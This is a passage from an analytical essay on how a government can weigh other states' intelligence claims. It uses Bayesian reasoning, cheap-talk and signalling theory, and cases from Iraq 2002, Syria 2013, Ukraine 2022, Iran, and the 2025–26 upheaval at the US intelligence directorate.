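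An empty search also greatly weakens a claim from a claimant whose sincerity is beyond doubt. It would lower the ministry's estimate from 63 percent to 35 percent, not far above where it started.

How much an empty search should lower the probability depends on how likely the inspectors were to find what they were looking for. If they had only a 20 percent chance of finding a small germ laboratory, an empty search would lower the probability from 39 to 35 percent. Australia's Office of National Assessments, which dismissed the inspections in advance, in effect set that chance close to zero. That assumption was more defensible for vials of bacteria than for an enrichment plant.

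### Three governments and one source

Suppose three governments now make the same accusation, and the ministry is sure that all three are sincere. If it gives each accusation a ratio of 4 and treats the three as independent, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the probability rises to 96 percent.

But if two of the governments are only passing on what the first one's informant said, they would repeat it whether or not the programme existed. Their statements then have a ratio of 1, so the correct figure is still 63 percent. Curveball's story carried this risk of counting one informant's claim several times.

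Double counting also makes a ministry slow to notice its mistake. After an empty search, the ministry that counted one source three times would still put the probability that the accusation is true at 90 percent, while the one that counted it once would put it at 35 percent. Based on its own estimate, the first ministry would be right to discount the inspectors' findings. Something like this may have happened in Australia, where the growing number of reports reassured analysts.

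In real cases, two reports are usually only partly independent. Two intelligence services may question the same informant separately, or use different informants but share an assumption about what a suspicious purchase means. The ministry then has to work out how much the second report adds to the first.

### Where the numbers come from

The obvious objection is that the inputs are invented. Nobody has measured how often a particular government makes accusations it does not believe, and the result depends heavily on that number. If the claimant bluffs 10 percent of the time when it has no sincere belief, its accusation raises the probability from 30 to 56 percent. If it bluffs 90 percent of the time, the probability rises only to 31 percent. An official who wants a particular answer can easily find assumptions that produce it.

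The prior matters at least as much. The table varies only the prior and keeps the original assumptions about the claimant and the search.

| Prior | After the accusation | If the accusation is certainly sincere | After the original accusation and an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 31% | 5% |
| 30% | 39% | 63% | 17% |
| 60% | 69% | 86% | 42% |

The comparisons are more reliable than any single figure, such as the 39 percent, which a ministry should not treat as a measurement. In every row, the accusation alone raises the probability only a little, certainty that the accuser is sincere raises it more, and a decent search that finds nothing brings it below where it started. Writing the numbers down also helps officials find out what they disagree about. Two of them may argue for weeks over whether Washington is lying, when they agree about that and differ on how likely the programme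 was to begin with.

The Canadian forecasts suggest that analysts can handle numerical probabilities well, but it is easy to apply the calculation to the wrong claim. A state may have a secret weapons programme but not produce a bomb within three years, and the agencies have been much better at judging whether a programme exists than when it will produce a bomb. A ministry deciding whether to support an urgent restriction needs a probability for the claim about timing.

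### How much a costless statement can convey

The example assumed a bluffing rate. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a classic game theory paper, explains how much a claimant can credibly say when its interests differ from the listener's. It studies what economists now call cheap talk, meaning statements that a speaker can make without expense or penalty, whether they are true or false.

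In their standard example, a threat can have any seriousness from 0 to 1, and every value is equally likely. Only the claimant knows the value. The receiving state wants its response to match the threat, so a threat of 0.4 calls for a response of 0.4. The claimant always wants a response stronger by a fixed amount, *b*, which both sides know. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wanted.

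If the receiving state took every report literally, the claimant would add *b* to the truth. The receiving state would learn to subtract it, the claimant would add more, and exact figures would no longer convey any information. Crawford and Sobel proved that the claimant can credibly report only broad categories, such as "low", "medium" and "high". Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and repaired mistakes in the proof, but the theorem was correct.

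The widths of the categories follow from the claimant's temptation to exaggerate. When a threat lies exactly on the boundary between two categories, the claimant must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would shift the boundary in its own favour. The receiving state answers each message with the midpoint of its category. Together these conditions make each category 4*b* wider than the one below it. If there are N categories and their widths add up to 1, the lowest has a width of (1 − 2N(N−1)*b*)/N. A width must be more than zero, so N different messages are possible only if

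**2N(N−1)*b* < 1**

With a mild bias of *b* = 0.05, at most three messages are possible. The calculation for three messages, 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05, gives 0.6, which is below the limit of 1, but for four messages, 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 gives 1.2.

| Message | Threats it covers | Receiving state's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

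At the first boundary, 0.13, the claimant would like a response of 0.18. That is halfway between 0.07 and 0.30, so the claimant gains nothing by exaggerating. The claimant is most precise when it reports a small threat. Its "high" message covers more than half the scale, so a receiving state that hears it can be confident that the threat is not small but cannot tell a middling threat from the worst possible one.

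As the bias grows, the number of possible messages falls. According to *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), the fourth message disappears when *b* reaches 1/24, the third at 1/12 and the second at 1/4. At *b* = 0.25, the condition fails even for two messages, since 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.25 is exactly 1. No claim is then credible, so the receiving state should act as if none had been made.

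In 2002, the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" resembled the "high" message because it covered everything from leftover mustard gas to a nuclear bomb. When Cheney said there was "no doubt" about such weapons, he did not specify which kind. This example illustrates the model but does not test it, because a test requires knowing the speaker's bias, and nobody can set a government's bias or observe it directly. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) proposes a test for language models, whose bias researchers can set. A language model that reveals clearly more categories than the formula allows is more candid than a self-interested speaker would be.

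### Motives that change with the issue

A country's bias, *b*, can change from one claim to the next. In the 1980s, American officials had reasons to play down Pakistan's nuclear work, and in 2002 they had reasons to play up Iraq's. A ministry that gave the United States a single credibility score would have corrected in the wrong direction at least once. A ministry therefore has to estimate *b* separately for each claim, by asking what the claimant would want if the danger did not exist.

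Discussing several issues together can also make a claim more credible. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the example of a seller with two products and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller wants any sale, so the buyer learns nothing from its praise for either product. But the seller can credibly say which product is better, since it earns the same whichever one the buyer chooses. This advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain.

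A ministry could use the same idea by asking the claimant which of two suspected programmes is further along, or which two of the five restrictions it would keep if the ministry could adopt only two. A claimant that exaggerates every danger may still rank them honestly. However, the method depends on the claimant not caring which one the ministry picks, and Wolitzky warns that even slight preferences might determine the answer. In 2002 Washington was accusing both Iraq and North Korea but preparing for war only with Iraq, so its ranking of the two would have been very weak evidence.

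Another option is to ask two governments with different biases. If each knows the truth and cannot be sure what the other will say, lying is risky, because a contradiction may lead to a response that neither wants. Wolitzky describes a version in which both governments are completely honest, but calls one of its assumptions "not necessarily" realistic. The method fails if both governments got their information from the same informant.

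### Signals that cost something

A claimant can make itself more believable by sending a costly signal, an action it would be less willing to take if it did not believe its own claim. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to send one. A leader can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as troop movements, or tie his hands by ensuring that backing down later would hurt him, for instance with a public promise that voters would punish him for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. *Introduction* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s, when the United States was trying to convince others that it would fight for distant allies.

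Fearon's theory is about whether a state will carry out a threat or keep a commitment. A leader has direct knowledge of his own intentions but not of another country's laboratories, so a ministry that applies the theory to risk claims can learn at most what the claimant believes.

The sacrifice must also be one that a bluffer would refuse to make. Suppose a restriction is worth 30 to a claimant that fears a weapon, and 10 to one that merely wants to hold back a commercial rival. Both would give up trade worth 5 to win support for the restriction, so the ministry would learn nothing from that sacrifice. Only the frightened claimant would give up trade worth 20. In the running example, the first sacrifice leaves the probability at 39 percent and the second raises it to 63 percent. The ministry should therefore compare the sacrifice with what the claimant would gain if the threat were false,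 though that gain is harder to estimate than the sacrifice.

Tied hands may be more useful to a receiving state, because the claimant can commit itself to a test. It could promise to lift sanctions if inspectors with full access find nothing within a year. A claimant that is bluffing or unsure of its evidence would dislike that promise. Canada's compromise at the UN in February 2003 was somewhat similar. It set tasks and a deadline for Iraq, and would have made it awkward for Washington to ignore the results. Washington turned it down and so passed up an easy way to strengthen its case, though this does not prove bluffing, because a government that is certain and in a hurry would also refuse.

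Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, uses similar reasoning to explain how states that distrust each other begin to cooperate. He defines trust as the belief that another state would rather cooperate than take advantage. A gesture builds trust if it is small enough for a well-meaning state to risk but large enough that a state intending to cheat would not make it. He argues that Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the West in this way by cutting arms and withdrawing from Afghanistan. These events fit his theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the Soviet Union could no longer afford its commitments.

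For a receiving state, the nearest equivalent is a claimant that accepts the limits it asks of others. By that standard, the five nuclear-weapon states did not help their credibility at the 2026 review conference. A receiving state can also influence how much it learns. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining power facing a rising one and finds that limited containment makes the rising power's friendly gestures more believable, because faking them brings less reward. Similarly, a bluffing claimant has less to gain from a ministry that offers only modest restrictions at first.

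### What a preventive war reveals

War demands about as much sacrifice as any signal a state can send, but it may reveal less about the state's beliefs than it appears to. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can secretly invest in a weapon and a rival that can attack before the weapon is ready. If the rival can see the investment, its threat to attack deters the first state from investing, and there is no war. If the investment may be hidden, the rival may attack on suspicion alone. War becomes more likely as information gets worse, and as the expected shift in power grows relative to the losses from fighting.

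A state can decide to start a preventive war without being sure that its enemy will get the bomb. If it thinks the bomb would hurt it twenty times as much as a war that would certainly prevent it, it may attack at any probability above 5 percent. In a summary of their argument, Debs and Monteiro call Iraq the paradigm case of the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Cheney, under which the United States should treat unlikely catastrophes as if they were certain. On this view, Washington was sincere in its reasons for invading, but the invasion showed only that it found the risk intolerable.

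The theory also explains why Washington attacked Iraq, which had no nuclear programme, and not North Korea, which had one. Debs and Monteiro note that North Korea could inflict terrible damage on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, whereas American officials expected to beat Iraq with fairly limited losses. The choice of target therefore depended more on how damaging a war would be than on how strong the evidence was. A foreign ministry that inferred from American behaviour that the case against Iraq was stronger would have been wrong, because the case against North Korea was stronger.

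Lake disagrees with part of this. He thinks the administration was certain and wrong, rather than weighing an uncertain risk. The intelligence agencies' moderate confidence about a future Iraqi bomb fits Debs and Monteiro's account, while Cheney's professed certainty fits Lake's, unless Cheney was only trying to win support for the war. The disagreement has limited practical importance for a receiving state, since in neither account did the decision to invade rest on stronger evidence than the agencies had.

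Lake's other, more important criticism is that the administration judged success by whether it removed Saddam and gave no realistic thought to the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. Acting on a claim is only strong evidence of conviction if the claimant expects to lose a lot by doing so. The war cost Washington an enormous amount, but if Washington had expected it to be short and cheap, its willingness to fight was weaker evidence of conviction than the eventual cost suggests.

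Many governments took Saddam's evasiveness as a sign of guilt, and Australia's Office of National Assessments treated it as close to proof. Lake thinks Saddam wanted to keep Iran and Iraq's Shia majority unsure about his weapons. Debs and Monteiro accept that he may have been addressing several audiences, but note that he had been doing so for more than a decade, so it does not explain why war came in 2003. A ruler with that motive would be evasive whether or not he had weapons, so under Bayes' rule his evasiveness should have a likelihood ratio only a little above 1.

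### Evidence that the claimant cannot show

A claimant could avoid most of these problems by producing its evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with situations in which a speaker can withhold information but not falsify it. In those situations, speakers with the strongest evidence show it. Listeners then infer that anyone who stays silent has weaker evidence, which gives speakers with the next strongest evidence a reason to show theirs too. But this reasoning fails when a claimant has a respectable excuse for silence, as intelligence agencies nearly always do.

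The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call the problem a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*. A state faces it when it would gain by exposing a violation but would be harmed by how others react to the details. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, which alerted Serbian leaders to go back and destroy the graves. If the state removes the sensitive details, it protects its methods but gives others less reason to believe it.

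American presidents have resolved the dilemma in different ways. Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, also by Carnegie and Carson, recalls that Eisenhower had photographs showing that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles, but kept them secret during the 1960 election campaign. In 1962 Kennedy published detailed photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which persuaded people but considerably damaged American intelligence methods. In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency accused Russia of secret nuclear tests without giving details, and Moscow called the charge groundless. Partial disclosure did not work much better that year. When Washington released a video that appeared to show an Iranian crew removing an unexploded mine from a tanker, even some allies doubted what it proved.

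Carnegie and Carson propose that states give their evidence to an international body that can keep it secret, examine it and publish only its conclusions. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted rules to protect such evidence, and the United States then supplied intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević and other leaders. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have some procedure for confidential information.

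Carnegie and Carson's main nuclear evidence comes from the IAEA. For *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they collected data on the intelligence that states gave the agency and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency strengthened its protection of secrets, states shared more intelligence and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing follows closely from the theory. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to secrecy rules, because the agency also gained new inspection powers after 1991, and the end of the Cold War changed many governments' reasons for wanting a bomb.

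The value of such a body to a receiving state depends on what it can check. If it can only examine the documents, it will mostly catch bluffs. If it stops half of them in the running example, the likelihood ratio of an accusation that gets through rises from 1.5 to about 2.1, and the probability that the accusation is true is 48 percent instead of 39. A sincere mistake would probably pass, as Curveball's technically plausible story did inside the American government. A body that can also send inspectors to the site can catch the mistake, which is why the IAEA's view of the Niger documents and the aluminium tubes was worth more than another intelligence service's endorsement.

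Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, two former IAEA officials quoted by LobeLog, also criticize the arrangement. They object that the agency has no established process for sharing intelligence with the accused state or with its own governing board. They prefer the practice under the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests, where the accuser presents its case to a council of member states and the accused can answer before the council decides about an inspection. An accuser with an informant to protect would then face the disclosure dilemma again. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectors, but considers it critical to effective verification.

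No procedure can make a government share intelligence it wants to withhold. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that states can decide who comes under scrutiny by choosing when to share intelligence, so a body may judge every file correctly and still see mainly files on one side's rivals. Their article *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* argues that governments that enforce the rules sometimes avoid publicising violations, because news of cheating makes it look common and frightens the cheater's neighbours. A ministry that hears no accusation against a country should therefore be slow to conclude that the powerful states have found nothing there.

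## Checking how an estimate was made after the Iraq reforms

In a Bayesian calculation, a claimant's working methods mainly affect the false-positive rate, which is how often its analysts believe in a danger that does not exist. After the invasion of Iraq, the United States and Britain rewrote their analysts' rules to make such mistakes rarer. Both countries publish these rules, so a foreign ministry can learn what an estimate is supposed to contain, even though it seldom sees the full estimate and almost never sees the reports behind it.

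### What American analysts should disclose

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. According to Curlee and Feinberg's *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (2026), an essay by two former officials, the failure over Iraq helped build support for the act, which people usually connect with the attacks of September 11, 2001. The act created a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the agencies. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the NIEs, moved from the CIA's control to the new director's office (ODNI). The act also required the office to make someone responsible for keeping analysis "timely, objective, independent of political considerations", as quoted in ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

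Directive 203, which ODNI first issued in 2007 and rewrote in 2015, turns this into nine standards. Several address specific failures over Iraq. Analysts should describe how good their sources are, including each source's access, motives and possible bias, so simply calling an informant like Curveball "credible" would no longer be enough. When a judgment depends on an assumption, they should say so and explain what follows if the assumption is wrong. They should also assess plausible alternative explanations and name developments that would change their minds.

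Another standard requires analysts to explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. Had it applied in 2002, they would have had to explain why they had grown more certain that Iraq had biological weapons.

Under the directive, analysts should also bring significant disagreements between agencies to the reader's attention. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, readers had to look in an annex to find the State Department's doubts that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. By the time of the 2007 estimate on Iran, the agencies had committed to showing such disagreements in the key judgments and giving the reasons for them. The heads of the agencies that collected the intelligence also had to submit formal reviews of how credible their own sources were.

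The 2007 version of Directive 206, which covers sourcing, required "consistent and structured sourcing information" for all significant reporting behind a judgment or a confidence level, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*. Directive 203 "strongly" encourages analysts to add a source summary statement, a short passage on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole and on which ones matter most.

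Very little of this reaches the public, because unclassified versions usually omit the sourcing. A government with an intelligence relationship with Washington can still ask specifically for the source summary statement. One sentence from it could show that a judgment depends on a single informant, without identifying him.

### The British reforms

Lord Butler's inquiry recommended in 2004 that the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee be someone senior, "demonstrably beyond influence" and probably in their last post. It said the committee should state serious limitations in the intelligence next to its key judgments and reconsider how it expressed uncertainty. Butler also asked for a clearer line between assessment and advocacy whenever a government uses intelligence in public.

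In 2005 the British government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose holder leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation. PHIA's standards resemble the American ones but are sometimes looser. British analysts "may" state that an assumption is the linchpin of a judgment, whereas under Directive 203 American analysts should.

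In 2016 Sir John Chilcot's inquiry went further on officials' duties to ministers, finding that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that the intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The overstatement was in Blair's own foreword to the dossier, so correcting it would have required an official willing to contradict him, not just better drafting.

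### Probability words in Washington and London

The United States and Britain now give analysts a fixed set of words for likelihood, each tied to a probability range. The American ranges come from Directive 203, and the British ones from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
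| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

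The American and British scales differ most in the middle. An American analyst who puts an attack at 42 percent should call it "unlikely", while a British analyst with the same number should call it a "realistic possibility". A minister who received both papers might think the two allies disagreed. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges and no term for an even chance.

Confidence ratings differ too. In Britain they reflect the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or fast-moving the subject is. A low rating may therefore mean that the sources are poor or that the situation could change quickly, and a reader should ask which. The UK government expects analysts to explain the rating in a statement.

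### An Iraqi claim rewritten

In October 2002 the American agencies wrote that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological agents. The following version shows how the claim might read under the present standards, using only what some part of the US government knew at the time:

> Iraq probably has mobile plants for making biological agents (55–80 percent). We have low confidence in this judgment. Nearly all the reporting comes from one Iraqi exile, whom a foreign service controls and will not let us question. Three other people have given one report each, and the Defense Intelligence Agency considers one of them a fabricator. We have no photograph of a plant. We assume that Iraq resumed biological work after inspectors left in 1998. If it did not, little else supports this judgment. The exile may have invented his account, and satellite images show a wall across a route he described. Questioning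 him or visiting the sites he named could settle the matter. In December 2000 we reported that we could not confirm his story, and we still cannot.

The rewritten claim is still wrong, since Iraq had no such plants. The word "probably" is also a guess, because the directive gives no method for turning evidence into a percentage. The rewrite also depends on someone telling the drafters about the fabricator. But a minister who read this version would have known which man to ask about.

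### Whether the estimates got better

There is little public evidence on whether the reforms improved American analysis. ODNI grades the agencies' work against Directive 203, but the public seldom sees the results. Van Gelder (2019) questioned whether the rating scale for these reviews is reliable or valid and noted that the document describing it did not appear to be public.

Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues tested reliability in an experiment published the same year. Fifteen people used a rubric built from Directive 203 to grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual graders agreed poorly with one another despite training, but group averages were reliable, so the researchers recommended at least three graders for each report. The experiment does not show that reports with high grades are more often right.

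Curlee and Feinberg think that Directive 203 "did modestly improve matters", mainly by making different agencies' conclusions easier to compare. They add that its principles are close to those that Sherman Kent published in 1949. That seems about right, and it suggests that the agencies' main problem had been failing to apply such principles habitually. The confidence labels remain a weak point because the agencies still do not share criteria for assigning them.

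The reforms mainly help receiving states by making a well-made estimate easier to question. Nobody outside the agencies has shown that estimates have become more accurate. Even a large improvement would not by itself have restored other governments' trust, which two of the governments that had made the case against Iraq needed again in 2013.

### Syria, August 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. The United States and Britain blamed the Syrian government and prepared to strike it.

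The British government published a letter to the prime minister, David Cameron, from Jon Day, chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee. Day wrote that it was "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible for the attack, and that the committee had found no plausible alternative. The committee had high confidence in its judgments except on the Syrian government's precise motive for such a large attack at that moment. Members of parliament could therefore read the assessors' own words, including a stated limitation. This was much closer to what Butler had wanted than the 2002 dossier was. But the letter was short and described the supporting intelligence only in general terms.

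Cameron was also more careful than Blair had been. He told the House of Commons on 29 August that there was no "100 percent certainty" about who was responsible and that members had to make a judgment. He promised a second vote, after UN inspectors had reported, before any British attack. The Commons still rejected his motion, by 285 votes to 272.

Cameron said that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. But the vote is an imperfect measure of trust, because some members accepted the intelligence while doubting that air strikes would help, and others objected to deciding before the inspectors had finished. A government can learn more about whether another parliament believed a claim from the speeches than from the final count.

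The White House published the American paper a day later as a "government assessment", not as an NIE with recorded dissents. It expressed high confidence that the Syrian government had carried out the attack. It put the dead at 1,429, whereas the British letter had said at least 350, and Washington did not explain how it had reached such an exact number. The difference did not affect who fired the rockets, but it gave doubtful readers an easy reason to distrust the rest.

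Later evidence has supported the central claim. UN inspectors reported on 16 September that they had "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin delivered by rockets, although their mandate did not allow them to assign blame. Syria then joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2014 a UN human rights commission found that the attackers probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile.

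Russia blamed the rebels, and some critics in the West also doubted the official account. Two American weapons analysts, Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol, calculated that the rockets could fly only about two kilometres, so they could not have reached their targets from some of the launch areas Washington had suggested. This weakens the American account of where the rockets came from more than the case that the government fired them, since government forces also held positions closer to the targets.

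### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

American and British officials began warning allies in the autumn of 2021 that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. In early December US officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, perhaps early in 2022. Britain's Defence Intelligence posted President Vladimir Putin's invasion plan on Twitter the week before Russian forces crossed the border on 24 February 2022.

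People still remembered Iraq. On 3 February, when the State Department said that Russia planned to stage a fake attack as a pretext, Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for the evidence. The spokesman, Ned Price, replied in effect that his statement was the declassified information. Two weeks later, the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, acknowledged the earlier failures at the Security Council and said that he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one". He then described the steps he expected Russia to take.

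Blinken's claims were easier to test than Powell's had been. They had short deadlines, and anyone could buy satellite pictures of the Russian build-up. If Russia had not invaded by the spring, Washington would have been somewhat embarrassed. But outsiders could not have been sure the warnings were a false alarm, because Washington had publicized them partly to deter an invasion.

French and German officials remained doubtful that Russia would invade Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* after the invasion that French services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have an enormous cost and had thought Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv on the morning of the attack and had to leave by road. The allies disagreed mainly about whether Putin would order an invasion despite the cost, rather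 than about the number of troops.

The French wrongly assumed that Putin shared their accurate view of how much invading Ukraine would harm Russia, so more intelligence about Russian tanks would not have helped them much. American analysts made a similar mistake before India's nuclear tests of 1998. They also knew what a government could do but misjudged what it would choose to do.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also played down the danger in public and complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic. He later explained that open preparations would have wrecked the economy before any fighting began. Although Ukraine had the most to lose, his public statements were poor evidence of what he believed, and a third government that relied on them would have been misled.

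American officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days of the invasion. Scott Berrier, who then headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted to senators in March 2022 that he had been wrong to question the Ukrainians' will to fight. A government that believed all of Washington's claims would have prepared for the invasion but might also have decided that sending weapons was pointless.

### Dismissals in 2025 and 2026

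The reforms depend on analysts being able to report unwelcome findings without losing their jobs. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council assessed that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the activities of the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. President Donald Trump had used the opposite claim to justify deporting Venezuelans under a wartime law. As the standards recommend, the assessment noted that FBI analysts partly disagreed. According to Curlee and Feinberg, Joe Kent, chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, had pressed the council's acting chairman, Mike Collins, to "rethink" the assessment, and Collins refused.

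The government released the assessment in response to a public records request. A week later Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Gabbard's office said that the two opposed Trump and that the director was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence (Klepper, 2025, *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief*). The office gave no examples of their opposition. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied that without evidence, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

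New administrations often replace senior officials such as Collins. But the stated reason concerned the officials' attitude to Trump, not any error in their analysis, so it does little to answer Himes.

Koch (2025) reported for Fox News that in August Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials, whom she accused of politicizing and manipulating intelligence. Axios' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials* (2025) quotes Mark Zaid, a national security lawyer, who called the move "further proof of weaponization and politicization". Later that month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose early assessment of the damage from that summer's strikes on Iran had contradicted Trump's account. Officials cited a "loss of confidence" without elaborating.

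The council shrank further in 2026. By late June about 20 of its staff had left or lost their posts, including senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe. Gabbard resigned that month, and Trump temporarily replaced her with Bill Pulte, a housing regulator without national security experience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reported that ODNI employed little more than half of the roughly 2,000 people it had in January 2025.

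Supporters of the cuts have some grounds for saying the office was too large. Some former intelligence officials agree that it had grown far beyond what Congress intended, and the CBS News report *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* cites a source who said that those removed in June had no tasks or outdated ones. This explanation is plausible for some administrative jobs, but less so for the officers who oversaw analysis of Russia and China.

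Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* observes that the removals and reorganisations took place without any change in the related laws. Directive 203 provides an ombudsman to whom analysts can complain in confidence about political pressure. The ombudsman reports to the deputy director for mission integration, and one of Pulte's first acts was to fire the head of the Office of Mission Integration. A foreign ministry that checked only the published safeguards would not have noticed these changes.

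Some of the damage may be reversible. In July, the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor, as director of national intelligence (ABC News, *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence*, 2026). *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) described him as trying to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies. His predecessor had sent officers back to their home agencies, and by November Clayton was asking some of them to return (Political Wire, *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts*, 2026).

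Other problems have outlasted Gabbard and Pulte. A November 2026 Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*, cited officials who said the CIA had stopped writing assessments jointly with the council. The CIA replied that it "participates fully" in the council's process. If the officials are right, foreign governments will see fewer papers in which rival agencies have to record their disagreements, and such disagreements were the best warning in the 2002 estimate.

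Two former officials and one current official also told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House. The officials did not say on which subjects, so outsiders cannot tell how common this is. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that the dismissals teach analysts that they can protect their jobs only by staying silent.

Bayes' rule suggests how a receiving state should adjust for fear among analysts. Suppose that analysts who are free to disagree would endorse a true accusation 80 percent of the time and a false one 20 percent of the time. If fear makes half of those who would have rejected an accusation endorse it instead, those rates rise to 90 and 60 percent, and the likelihood ratio of an endorsement falls from 4 to 1.5.

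An estimate that rejects the accusation is equally strong evidence whether the analysts are free or frightened. If free analysts would reject a true accusation 20 percent of the time and a false one 80 percent, and frightened analysts would do so 10 and 40 percent of the time, the ratio is one to four for both groups. American estimates that contradict the White House therefore deserve about as much attention as before, while those that support it need more outside confirmation. If frightened analysts write nothing, the missing estimate is also a clue, but foreign governments rarely learn that one is missing.

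### Questions to ask about an estimate

A small ministry can ask the claimant's embassy or liaison officer the following questions. It will not get answers to all of them, but the claimant can answer most without revealing a source.

1. **Who wrote this, and who approved the public text?** A paper from a leader's office may be accurate, but it has not necessarily gone through the process that records dissent.
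2. **What exactly do the analysts judge?** Existence, responsibility, intention and timing each need their own probability. In 2022 Washington was right that Russia would invade and wrong about how the war would go.
3. **What range does the probability word stand for, and on whose scale?**
4. **How many independent sources support the main judgment, and has the claimant questioned them itself?** The source summary statement should contain the answer.
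5. **Which agencies disagreed, and do they include the specialists?** On the aluminium tubes, the nuclear experts were in the minority.
6. **What else could explain the evidence?** The analysts should also be able to say what would change their minds, and whether anyone has looked for it.
7. **How does this differ from the last estimate on the subject?** If the judgment became firmer, the claimant should be able to say roughly what new information arrived. A change that coincides with a new policy and no new information is a warning sign.
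8. **What happened to the last officials who contradicted their leaders on this subject?** The claimant's diplomats may decline to answer, but newspapers often can.

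## Following a disputed claim through inspections in Iran, 2007–2015

In May 2005 the US intelligence agencies wrote with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In November 2007 they wrote with equally high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, a year and a half before the earlier judgment. Because nobody invaded Iran, other governments had to spend another eight years trying to work out which judgment was right from second-hand documents, Iranian denials and partial inspections.

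The suspicion had a solid basis. In August 2002 an Iranian dissident group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors then found that Iran had been hiding nuclear experiments from them for about two decades. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept stricter inspections, but it resumed enrichment in January 2006. The Security Council had imposed sanctions by the end of that year.

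### From "determined" to "halted"

The 2005 judgment concerned Iran's will to build a weapon. The agencies were less confident about its ability to do so, and judged with moderate confidence that it was unlikely to make one before the early or middle 2010s. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (2008), US estimates had put an Iranian bomb five to ten years away since the mid-1990s, a pattern one observer called a "rolling estimate".

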